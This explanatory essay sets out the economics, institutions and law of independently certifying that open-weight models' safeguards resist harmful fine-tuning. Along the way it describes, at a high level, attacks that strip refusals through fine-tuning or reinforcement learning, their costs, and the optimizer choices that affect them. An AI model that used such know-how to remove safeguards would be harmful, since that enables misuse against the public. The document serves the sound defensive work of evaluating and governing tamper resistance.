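This test requires harmful training examples, which commercial fine-tuning services may screen out. In the 2026 review, Casper and colleagues consider offering a fine-tuning interface as a stage before open release. They expect that developers would typically not restrict the training data at that stage, because developers would want to see realistic misuse. The 2024 paper describes broader, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process they like on the model but cannot copy its weights. It describes how to design an interface that is both flexible and secure as an open area of research.

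A developer that watched the attacks could train the final version to resist them but leave it vulnerable to other attacks. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. The non-profit OpenMined has tried something similar with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using secure areas inside Nvidia processors to protect both sides' material, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

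The certifier also has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one the developer will publish. With a closed model it might never find out whether the two were the same, but once open weights are published, it can repeat some of the runs on them. Fine-tuning involves chance, so the scores won't match exactly, but a large gap would suggest that the developer had swapped the model.

A copy of the weights avoids these problems and allows attacks that few interfaces would offer, such as rescaling the weights or cutting out parts of the network, but the certifier then has to provide the computers and security. As a compromise, the certifier can work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. For a certificate that covers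 several kinds of tampering, a copy or a secure room is clearly better. An interface is good enough for a first screening, because a failure found that way is conclusive.

### Secrecy that ends on release day

An open-weight developer needs to keep the weights secret only until release. If it sends them to a laboratory on 1 February and publishes on 1 March, a leak in mid-February would expose them two weeks early. Its own employees will have had access for much longer. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, since AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors.

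A leak is much more serious if the model then fails the test. Suppose developers submit 100 models, ten of them too dangerous to publish, and the laboratory has a 2% chance of leaking any one model. The expected number of dangerous models that leak is

10 × 0.02 = 0.2

If the developers published all 100 models without an outside test, they would release ten dangerous ones. On these invented figures, the risk of a leak is a reason to choose a secure laboratory, but doesn't justify skipping the outside test. The case for outside testing is weaker if the developers' own tests would have caught most of the ten.

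Developers often keep training data secret even after releasing a model's weights. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that publishing the data exposes developers to lawsuits over copyrighted or personal material, and that owners of valuable private data are unlikely to agree to publication. A certifier could inspect the data confidentially, which would reduce both problems.

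Inspection would not prove that the developer trained the published model on that data. As Zingg and colleagues point out, training the same model twice on the same data produces different weights, and very few organizations could afford to repeat the training anyway. Methods for verifying a training run efficiently do not yet work for the largest models. With earlier checkpoints, a certifier could repeat a short stretch of training and check whether the resulting weights roughly match the developer's, but most of the run would remain unchecked. A certificate that a developer filtered its data would therefore depend more on the developer's honesty than an attack result does.

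The laboratory must also keep secret the dangerous versions it makes during its tests, even after the model is released. Other people could fine-tune the published model themselves, but the laboratory's most harmful copy would save them from having to find good data and settings. Since that copy may be needed as evidence in an appeal, the laboratory could keep it encrypted and offline until the time for an appeal has passed, and delete the others.

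### Four kinds of dependence

A developer can first influence the result by choosing the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluations done under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, sometimes without the public learning who the evaluator was. They recommend standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor.

Payment matters even if the fee is the same for a pass and a fail, because the evaluator may hope for the next contract. One safeguard from other industries limits how much of an audit firm's income may come from a single client, typically to 10% or 15%. This would be hard to apply here. The Future of Life Institute's comparison included seven companies that had published weights. If a laboratory worked only for those seven, and all of them paid it the same amount, each would provide

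1 / 7 ≈ 14.3%

of its income. It would have to win every one of them as a client to stay below 15%, and it could not get below 10% at all. Brundage and colleagues accept that a higher limit may be necessary, or that audit firms may need other kinds of work.

A developer that controls the report can undo the benefit of selecting the auditor fairly and fixing its fee. The developer should be able to correct factual errors but not rewrite the conclusion. METR needed OpenAI's approval before it could publish its account of the gpt-oss review. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies get set opportunities to respond, and that auditors document the responses so that others can see what the company objected to. For open weights, being able to delay a report until after the release is as valuable to the developer as being able to edit it.

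Because the developer can end the relationship, a private evaluator faces the same pressure as an AI institute that depends on voluntary access. A contract could reduce this pressure by covering, for example, the developer's next three releases, whatever the result of the first.

The candidates compare as follows. No fine-tuning scheme exists yet, so the entries for the accredited laboratory assume that one would work like most other product testing.

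| Candidate | Access before release | Who selects it | Who pays | Who can edit or delay the report | Who can end the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything | The developer | The developer | The developer | Nobody outside the company |
| Contracted evaluator | Whatever the contract grants | The developer | Usually the developer | The developer, as far as the contract allows | The developer, by not renewing the contract |
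| AI institute | Mostly what the developer volunteers | The government | Taxpayers | The government, and the developer if they have agreed on it | The developer, by withholding its next model, or the government |
| Accredited laboratory | Whatever the scheme requires | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | The developer cannot change the result but may be able to keep it private | The developer, by going to another laboratory |
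| Independent researchers | Usually none to the finished model | Themselves | Universities and grants | Usually nobody | Nobody, once the weights are public |

Researchers are the most independent but have the worst access, and the reverse is true of the developer. Among the rest, the accredited laboratory would gain most from different rules, because a scheme could, without changing the test, stop the developer from choosing the laboratory and controlling the fee.

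### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in India shows how much such a change can achieve. Many industrial plants in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the two-year experiment, in which the researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random.

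Each plant in the reformed group got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-checked a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the re-checks. The remaining plants stayed in the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Auditors often reported readings just below the limit, whatever the plant was emitting. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard.

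The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, where a standard deviation measures how much emissions typically vary between plants. The reduction came mainly from the worst polluters.

The researchers introduced random assignment, pooled fees and re-checks together, so the experiment didn't measure how much each contributed. A scheme that copied only the pooled fees might not get the same result.

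### Ratings paid for by bond issuers

With credit ratings, the change went in the opposite direction. Rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the large American agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched for corporate bonds a few years before Standard & Poor's (S&P).

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

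Defenders of the system can reply that an agency needs a reputation for accuracy, since investors would ignore ratings they didn't trust. That need probably restrains an agency with thousands of small clients more than one that depends on a few large ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a few banks brought the agencies much of their business in mortgage securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor models and falling house prices explain part of this, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of who paid for the ratings. An evaluator of open-weight models would be in a similar position to the agencies, with a handful of large clients who return with every new model.

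### Remedies when there are few testers

Better incentives made the auditors in Gujarat report pollution more truthfully, but those auditors already knew how to measure it. Incentives wouldn't teach anyone to break a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff for evaluating the most advanced AI, and not all of them work on tampering. METR has roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20.

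Many of the available experts also own shares in the companies they would have to judge. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a company from leading its audit, but would let them help if they disclose the stake. They would also allow recent employees to do narrow technical tasks when a long waiting period would leave too few experts. These exceptions seem reasonable as long as someone without a stake chooses the attacks and signs the result.

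Re-checks work less well for fine-tuning tests than for pollution audits. An engineer who measures the same chimney soon after an auditor should get a similar reading. If a second laboratory breaks a model that the first one passed, the first may have been dishonest, less skilled or unlucky. Its records would show whether it did the runs it reported, but distinguishing poor skill from bad luck takes many re-checks. If laboratories certified 28 models a year and a regulator re-checked a fifth of them, it would do about six re-checks annually, or roughly one for each of five laboratories. Outside researchers could do more after release, since they can download the same files.

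Rotation, which requires a developer to switch laboratories every few years, is the least promising remedy. Each new laboratory would have to learn the developer's architecture and tools from scratch. In a field with few laboratories, the old one could also expect the developer to return soon, so it would still have a reason to be lenient.

If a regulator assigned the work, as few as two or three competent laboratories could be enough. Laboratories would gain nothing from leniency, because it would not bring them more work. The regulator would first have to exclude laboratories with a conflict of interest, which in a field this small might sometimes leave only one. Political resistance may be a bigger obstacle. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain bond issuers, but Congress reduced the plan to a study in the final law, and the financial regulator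 never adopted the plan.

Pooled fees do not require many laboratories either. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of funding, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, and think even a small levy could pay for many more audits. They do not yet recommend any of these sources because there is little evidence on how well they work. A pool makes little difference if the developer still chooses the laboratory, because the chosen laboratory gets the money.

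A right to publish is the easiest remedy to introduce, because an evaluator can write it into its next contract. For open weights, the right could take effect on the day the developer publishes the model, when the evaluator could report the score, the attack budget and any access the developer had refused. If the developer cancelled the release, the evaluator would keep its findings confidential, so the developer would have less reason to fear a strict test. Developers might hire evaluators who didn't insist on this right, so it would be much more effective if all the established evaluators demanded it.

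## What the testing costs and who bears the cost

A levy or a pool of fees has to cover the cost of the tests, but nobody is known to have published a price for certifying that a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that the debate about auditors has focused on access and neglected how much data and computing they need. A certifier has to pay for computing, expert staff, the grading of dangerous answers and secure facilities, and the developer loses time before the release.

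### The computing bill

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those count toward the total. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token.

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes such a model on 300 million tokens, the amount in the longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models. This is a generous budget, since O'Brien and colleagues used 80,000 different examples in that attack, more than they found in any comparable earlier test. The run takes

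6 × (32 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) = 5.76 × 10^19 operations

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so one chip would need

5.76 × 10^19 / (4 × 10^14) = 144,000 seconds = 40 hours

Renting an H100 cost close to $3 an hour in August 2026, according to Silicon Data figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). At that price, one run costs about $120 and 300 runs cost about $36,000. *TamperBench* made 320 fine-tuning runs per model, so 300 is a realistic number for testing one model.

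A laboratory that holds unreleased weights probably can't use the cheapest rental marketplaces. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists Amazon's reserved H100s at $5.97 an hour, which would double the bill to about $72,000. Prices also change quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents had risen 35% since January, so a laboratory with a fixed budget could afford about a quarter fewer runs.

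The real computing bill would be higher, partly because a very large model does not fit on one chip. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters fill the memory of 25 H100s, and training all of the parameters with a common method takes roughly 200 chips. In theory, 200 chips would finish the run in 12 minutes for the same $120, but in practice they lose time exchanging data. Attackers and testers can avoid much of this added expense by training only a small add-on to the weights.

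Reinforcement learning costs far more, because the model has to write many long answers before each adjustment. When Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss this way, they imagined an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing. At $3 per chip-hour, $1 million would buy about 28 times as many chip-hours as all 300 runs used.

The laboratory also has to question the retrained copies. Zloczower and colleagues saved 21 copies in each of their 96 runs, 2,016 in all, and gave each copy 1,000 harmful prompts and 600 general questions. They did not publish total chip-hours because their records did not cover all the answering, judging and building of defences.

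A rough estimate is possible for the larger model. If each of the 1,600 answers is 5,000 tokens long, as it might be for a model that reasons before answering, 21 copies write 168 million tokens. Writing takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and chips do it much less efficiently than training. At a tenth of the training speed, the answers take

2 × (32 × 10^9) × (1.68 × 10^8) / (4 × 10^13) ≈ 269,000 seconds ≈ 75 hours

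Questioning the copies would then cost almost twice as much as training them. Testing only the final copy from each run would take less than four hours, but it might miss the worst copy.

### The rest of the bill

The table estimates the cost of certifying one model. The figures for staff, graders and facilities are assumptions, not published prices.

| Item | Assumption | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
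| Fine-tuning | 300 runs of 40 chip-hours at $3 | $36,000 |
| Questioning the copies | 75 chip-hours per run at $3 | $67,500 |
| Fine-tuning specialists | Four people for ten weeks at $8,000 a week each | $320,000 |
| Expert graders | 500 hours at $150 | $75,000 |
| Secure facilities | A tenth of a yearly cost of $1 million | $100,000 |
| Total | | about $600,000 |

Paying the specialists accounts for more than half of the total cost, and all the computing accounts for about a sixth. A single seven-figure reinforcement learning attack would make computing the largest item.

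The graders' 500 hours would let two biologists each spend 15 minutes per answer on 200 answers from each of the five most harmful copies. They would cost more if they also had to write training data. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. A laboratory study of whether novices work better with the model's help would probably cost more than everything in the table.

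Secure facilities cost roughly the same however many tests the laboratory runs. Each model's share of that cost is $100,000 with ten tests a year but $500,000 with only two, which raises the total cost of testing a model to about $1 million.

The $600,000 total is at the upper end of the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a limited audit. But a limited audit involves no fine-tuning, so the total may be too low for a certificate that requires it.

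Testing also delays the release, and the laboratory's invoice does not include the cost of that delay. A crude estimate assumes that a model is worth what it cost to train and loses that value evenly over a year as better models replace it. A 30-day delay then costs about a twelfth of the training bill. Training gpt-oss-120b took an estimated $4.2 million in computing, so the delay would cost about $350,000. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates, partly from a consultancy, that training programmes at the 2026 frontier cost hundreds of millions of dollars. For a $300 million programme, the delay would cost $25 million, far more than the test.

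A laboratory can shorten the delay by starting while the developer is still preparing the launch, or by renting more chips. The 12,000 hours of fine-tuning would take 50 days on ten chips and five days on 100. But chips are not always available. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that when the firm looked for 64 of them in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out.

Cutting the time for analysis is riskier. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that outside evaluators often get little time, which can make their tests less rigorous.

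### Why the attacker pays less

An attacker can stop after the first success. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper about a defence against harmful reinforcement learning, reports that turning a basic model into a harmful assistant from scratch takes 500 to 2,560 chip-hours, about 270 to 1,400 times as many as the paper's attacks. An attack therefore takes just under two chip-hours, or about $6 at H100 prices. An attacker who downloads a copy already stripped of its safeguards pays nothing for training.

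A certifier has to keep searching after a failure. To show that someone who makes 200 random runs has at most a 5% chance of success, it needs about 12,000 failed runs. For the 32-billion-parameter example, the fine-tuning alone would cost

12,000 × $120 = $1.44 million

while the attacker's 200 runs would cost $24,000.

Information from the developer can make the search cheaper. *DETER* (2026), which presents another defence, reports that fine-tuning is weaker when its optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, differs from the one used in the original training. For example, attacks with the common AdamW optimizer were slower against models trained with one called Muon. *TamperBench*, however, found AdamW a good default for attacking Llama-3.1-8B, and trying two alternatives made the attacks no stronger. A certifier that doesn't know how the developer trained the model may have to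 search with several optimizers, and each additional search can cost as much as the first.

The attacker's advantage is smaller if causing harm takes more than removing the model's refusals. Someone who wants to teach a model new skills in biology may need specialist data and reinforcement learning, but a wealthy enough attacker could outspend the certifier.

### When the burden is justified

The European Union's principle of proportionality limits how much evaluation a regulator may demand, because any measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougán and colleagues apply these requirements to AI evaluations, drawing on workshops held by the Commission's AI Office, where several of them work.

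A suitable evaluation provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. It should reflect real conditions, detect differences between models, measure something relevant to the harm and use sound measurement methods. A test that uses only prompts would not be suitable evidence that safeguards survive fine-tuning.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is both at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes money, time and intrusion into the developer's business, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. If a guided search of 100 fine-tuning runs reliably found fine-tuned copies as harmful as those from 300 random runs, a regulator could not justify demanding the 300 random runs.

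A balanced evaluation must not impose a burden clearly out of proportion to what it reveals. Mougán and colleagues weigh the burden against the risk and the provider's size, and consider whether the provider caused its own difficulties. A company that announces a launch date before arranging any tests would therefore have a weak case for complaining that the testing is rushed.

They recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. In their example, a regulator wants to know whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. HonestCyberEval shows the model the code that contains the flaw, so a model that fails with this help is unlikely to succeed without it. If the model succeeds, the regulator can require BountyBench, which is more realistic and harder to set up, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws and appears to cost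 the most.

The same approach works for the capability claim. When testing durability, the certifier can stop once a cheap attack succeeds, but has to spend more if the attack fails.

A university might want to publish a general model with seven billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. At the same speed and price as before, training would take about 14,600 chip-hours and cost $44,000, so the $600,000 test would cost almost 14 times as much as the model. For $8,000, a specialist could instead spend a week removing the model's refusals and testing it with relevant documents. Ten fine-tuning runs on 300 million tokens each would add about $260. If the unrestricted model turned out to be much less capable than models already available, further testing would be hard to justify. If it proved unusually good at designing pathogens, however, a regulator should continue testing, and somebody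 other than the university would have to pay because the university's budget is small.

Suppose a company spent $300 million on a model close to the best closed ones. The model's refusals may fail on the first day of testing, which would settle the durability claim cheaply. The capability claim would still require expert graders, because the model may score so well on exams that they no longer distinguish it from a more dangerous one. The full $600,000 test would cost 0.2% of the training programme, and adding a $1 million reinforcement learning attack would bring the total to about 0.5%. That expense is easy to justify because nobody can withdraw the model after release. Whether the test has to delay the release by 30 days is a harder question, since the delay would cost about 8% on the crude estimate above.

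Mougán and colleagues offer no formula for these decisions. They accept that nobody yet has good methods for comparing the information from different tests or weighing it against the burden, and they ask researchers to record what their evaluations cost. One of the paper's authors discloses a stake in Irregular, which sells evaluations and could gain from greater demand for them.

### Who could pay

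Starting with cheap tests would also reduce the total bill. If 28 model families a year all had the full test, it would cost $16.8 million. If only eight needed it and the other 20 passed the $8,260 screening, the total would be

8 × $600,000 + 20 × $8,260 ≈ $5.0 million

Whoever receives the invoice may be able to pass the cost on.

| Who pays | Who finally bears the cost | Small firms | Universities and free releases |
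|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, per model | Its investors and paying customers | May be unable to afford a full test | Some would stop publishing unless exempt |
| Large developers, through a levy | Their investors and paying customers | Pay nothing | Can continue |
| Taxpayers | The general public | Pay no fee but may have to wait | Can continue but may have to wait |
| Philanthropy | Donors, and taxpayers where gifts are tax-deductible | Depend on what donors choose to fund | Depend on what donors choose to fund |
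| Hosting platforms or commercial users | Their investors and customers | Pay if they use models commercially | Can continue if non-commercial use stays free |

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that developers should pay because they create the risk and profit from it, but should not choose their evaluator or influence the outcome. It proposes fee bands based on the expected workload, including work on material changes to a model. Additional assessments would need an independently approved scope and budget, so a developer would not face an open-ended bill each time someone discovered a new attack.

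The proposal borrows from the American system in which drug companies pay fees towards the review of their products. That system waives the application fee for a small company's first drug, and a similar waiver could protect start-ups here. Without one, a fee per model would be hardest on free releases, because their developers can't recover it by charging more. The fee might also lead developers to delay useful updates that would require another test.

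Commercial users benefit from certificates and could share the cost. The 2026 proposal would add them to the pool as the market grows, and Brundage and colleagues suggest payments from businesses in high-stakes or regulated sectors. However, if one bank paid for a certificate, every other bank that used the model would benefit without paying, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. A hosting platform could collect the money instead. Charging two cents for each of gpt-oss-120b's three million monthly downloads would raise $60,000 a month and pay for a full test in ten months. But the test has to happen before the first download, less popular models would raise very little, and users could move to a platform that didn't charge.

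If public money paid for the testing, free models could still be released without charge. Public funding also suits a test that mainly benefits people who never use the model. But taxpayers would be subsidising some very rich companies.

Donors already fund related work. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, helped raise about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and RAND to evaluate AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). RAND's *Canary* adds that RAND also supports related research from its own discretionary funds and through partners. METR's share would pay for about 28 full tests, roughly one year's releases, but the donors did not give it for certificates. Although METR is funded by donations, it still depends partly on the AI companies it studies, which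 give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

Grants are better suited to developing tests than to running them year after year. Once somebody has paid for a good set of attacks and questions, every laboratory can use it. *TamperBench*, for example, is free software, and the non-profit Center for AI Safety provided the computers for its experiments. Certification needs steadier funding, because a donor may lose interest while developers keep publishing models.

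A levy on large developers would provide that income without charging for each release. If the seven companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison that had published weights split the $5 million equally, each would pay about $710,000. But if only companies that publish weights had to pay, they would have a small reason to stop publishing them. If companies with only closed models also had to pay, they could fairly object to subsidising free competitors. Using the levy to fund tests of closed models too, with each company's share based on its AI revenue, could address that objection.

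## Liability and legal protection for certifiers

The estimate of $600,000 for a full test leaves out the damages a certifier might owe if its certificate proves wrong. One lawsuit over a serious attack could bankrupt a small laboratory, so some people want the law to protect those involved in certification.

Legal protection of this kind is often called a "safe harbor", a rule that shields someone from liability if they meet certain conditions. The term covers three protections that a law could grant separately. The first helps a developer defend itself in court if it obtained a certificate. The second shields a certifier whose certificate turns out to be wrong. The third protects a researcher who attacks a safeguard in good faith.

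### When a certifier answers to strangers

A developer can sue its certifier under their contract. People outside the contract who relied on the certificate find it harder to sue, especially if they lost only money.

The classic American case is *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in 1931. Accountants for Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, certified a balance sheet that showed a net worth of more than $1 million, and supplied 32 signed copies. They knew that Stern would show the copies to lenders, but didn't know which lenders. The company was in fact insolvent, and its managers had falsified the books. Ultramares, a lender that had insisted on seeing a certified balance sheet, lost money when Stern collapsed.

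The court refused to hold the accountants liable to Ultramares for mere carelessness. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". That concern is stronger for a certificate for open weights, because the laboratory cannot know who will download them.

Ultramares could still sue for fraud, which, according to Casebriefs' *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, includes "the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none". Under this rule, a laboratory that claimed 300 fine-tuning runs after doing 30 could owe damages to strangers, though it would owe them nothing if it did all 300 runs badly but honestly.

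Many American courts, including California's, now follow a somewhat broader rule, section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under this rule, a professional who carelessly supplies false information is liable for the financial losses of a limited group of people, those whom the professional intended to guide, or knew the client intended to guide, in that kind of transaction. A bank could probably sue if the laboratory knew the bank would use the certificate to decide whether to run the model, but a company that merely found the certificate online probably could not. In a case reproduced in Harvard's *Economic Harm*, an investor relied on an audit report to buy a company's shares, which became worthless. The court applied section 552 and ruled for the auditor.

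Section 552 extends liability further when someone has a public duty to provide the information, letting anyone the duty is meant to protect claim damages. A law that made certificates compulsory might therefore increase certifiers' liability even if it didn't mention damages.

Courts are more willing to allow claims by people with physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a woman said she had slipped on her kitchen floor in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal. She alleged that the magazine's publisher, Hearst, had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. The California Court of Appeal held that a company that endorses a product for its own gain must take ordinary care, even towards buyers with whom it has no contract. The court let the claim proceed without deciding whether Hearst had been careless.

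The precedent is narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the same court dismissed a claim against a magazine over a product advertised in its pages, and called *Hanberry* the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for such a product. But a certifier is more like Hearst, which vouched for the shoes, than like a magazine that only sells advertising space.

The court also refused to make Hearst liable without fault. One reason was that Hearst had at most examined samples, so it could not vouch for every pair. This reason is weaker for open weights, because users can download the exact file that the laboratory tested. The other reason, that Hearst neither made nor supplied the product, would still protect a certifier.

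### The certifier of the PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, as European law required before PIP could sell the implants. After French authorities stopped the sales in 2010, thousands of women sued TÜV, which replied that PIP had deceived it too.

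Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that TÜV should have made surprise visits, checked PIP's purchasing records or tested the implants. In 2017 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to do any of these things, but that a certifier with evidence that a product might not meet the requirements had to take all necessary steps to find out. The Court left national law to decide when patients could claim damages, and Schmitt lost in Germany later that year.

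A French appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021, after about ten years of litigation. The lesson for a model certifier is to follow up warning signs. If a laboratory saw signs in a developer's training logs that the file it had received was not the one the developer planned to publish, it could not safely ignore them on the grounds that its contract covered only fine-tuning.

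### A certified model in a criminal's hands

Suppose a laboratory certifies that a model scores at most 0.30 on a test of hazardous biology after any of six listed attacks, each lasting up to 5,000 training steps. The developer publishes the model. A criminal fine-tunes it and uses its advice to make a toxin that injures 50 people, who sue the laboratory under American law.

They first have to show that the laboratory owed them a duty of care. None of them had read the certificate, which would normally defeat a claim based on a false statement. But *Hanberry* relies on another section of the Restatement, 311, which deals with false information that leads to physical harm. Section 311 also covers third parties whom the speaker should have expected to be endangered when someone else relied on the information. Here the developer relied on the certificate when it published the model, and the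 laboratory knew that a mistake could endanger the public. The argument is plausible, but no court is known to have applied it to AI. It fails if the developer knew too much about the model's weaknesses to reasonably rely on the certificate.

The victims also have to prove a breach, meaning the laboratory tested less carefully than a competent evaluator would have. A wrong certificate doesn't prove this, because even a good laboratory sometimes misses an attack that works. If the laboratory skipped one of the six attacks or tested the wrong file, the breach would be obvious. If it ran every attack but chose poor training settings, experts would have to argue about what competent evaluators do, since no recognized standard exists.

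Causation is probably the hardest part. The victims have to show that they would not have been hurt if the laboratory had done its job. A jury might see a 60% chance that a failing result would have stopped the release, and a 50% chance that the criminal would have failed without this model. If the two are independent, the chance that a careful test would have prevented the injuries is

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

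American courts usually require victims to show a more than 50% chance that the certificate led to their harm, so the victims would lose. They would have a better case if the developer had promised in writing not to publish without a certificate and no similar model was available.

The laboratory would also argue that the criminal is to blame, because a deliberate crime often breaks the legal link between someone's carelessness and the harm. Section 449 of the Restatement makes an exception when the risk of such a crime is what made the conduct careless. That exception fits a careless fine-tuning test well, because the test's purpose is to find out what a malicious person could do with the model. Judges may still hesitate to hold a small laboratory liable for a terrorist's crime.

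The laboratory's best protection is the attack budget stated in the certificate. If the criminal used 50,000 steps, the attack exceeded the budget and the laboratory misrepresented nothing. The budget is no defence if the criminal stayed within it, for example by using one of the listed attacks for 3,000 steps. Often nobody will know how many steps the criminal took, which hurts the victims because they have to prove their case.

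A general disclaimer would protect the laboratory less than an attack budget, which defines what the laboratory claimed rather than limiting what it owes if the claim is false. Good Housekeeping's seal promised only a replacement or refund, but the California Court of Appeal held that this did not limit Hearst's liability for injuries. The court also rejected the argument that calling the shoes "good ones" was merely an opinion. A laboratory that let the developer advertise the model as "certified to survive fine-tuning" might lose the protection of the budget, since it would have lent its name to a much broader claim.

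### A government certifier

If a US government agency had issued the certificate, the victims would probably lose much sooner. *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) concerned a fire that killed 124 people on a Boeing 707. The plaintiffs argued that federal officials had carelessly certified the aircraft even though a lavatory waste bin did not meet fire-safety rules. American law lets people sue the government for negligence, but not over decisions that Congress left to officials' discretion. The Supreme Court held that this exception covered the decision to check only parts of a manufacturer's work.

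The exception does not protect officials who ignore a specific mandatory rule, because they have no discretion to do so. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that officials had licensed it without required test data, and the Court allowed the case to proceed. An agency that chose to run 50 fine-tuning attacks would probably be immune, but one that ran 50 when a regulation required 200 might not be. Even then, a separate exception for misrepresentation could block the claim.

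Immunity from lawsuits would make it easier for an AI institute to issue certificates, but people harmed by a certified model could then sue only the developer and the criminal who misused it.

### What survived in California's SB 813

California considered giving developers of certified models strong legal protection, but dropped it. Under the March 2025 draft of SB 813, certification by a state-approved private body would have defeated lawsuits over injuries and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that this would protect even a company that noticed serious faults in certified self-driving software and used it anyway. The committee also feared that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of these certifiers.

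The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the protection. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the May 2025 version would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but victims could have offered evidence to the contrary. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) does not list the presumption among the provisions of the January 2026 draft.

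The final text of September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither version. The state may recognise companies, partnerships, universities, non-profits and individual auditors as independent verification organizations. Verifiers may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee may not depend on the result. The state must also set procedures for suspending or removing verifiers that consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity, among other things. BSA, the software industry group, objected that the bill sets few objective minimum qualifications.

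The only remaining clause on lawsuits makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that someone's development, modification or use of AI caused harm. According to Mondaq, the clause's exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt a developer, for example if the auditor warned about a weakness and the developer published the model anyway. The clause applies only to an audit that follows a standard identified under the law, and no such standard for tamper resistance exists yet.

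The law gives verifiers no immunity. In the toxin example, the developer could show the jury its audit, but the laboratory that performed the audit would have to defend itself under ordinary law.

### Researchers who attack safeguards

If a researcher breaks a model's safeguard, the developer could sue for breach of its licence or terms of use, or close the researcher's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows responsible disclosure rules. A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts from suspension and give them an independent way to appeal.

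A researcher who has downloaded the weights has little need for the technical safe harbor but still needs the legal one. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2, for instance, forbids intentionally removing safety measures, which is what a fine-tuning test tries to do.

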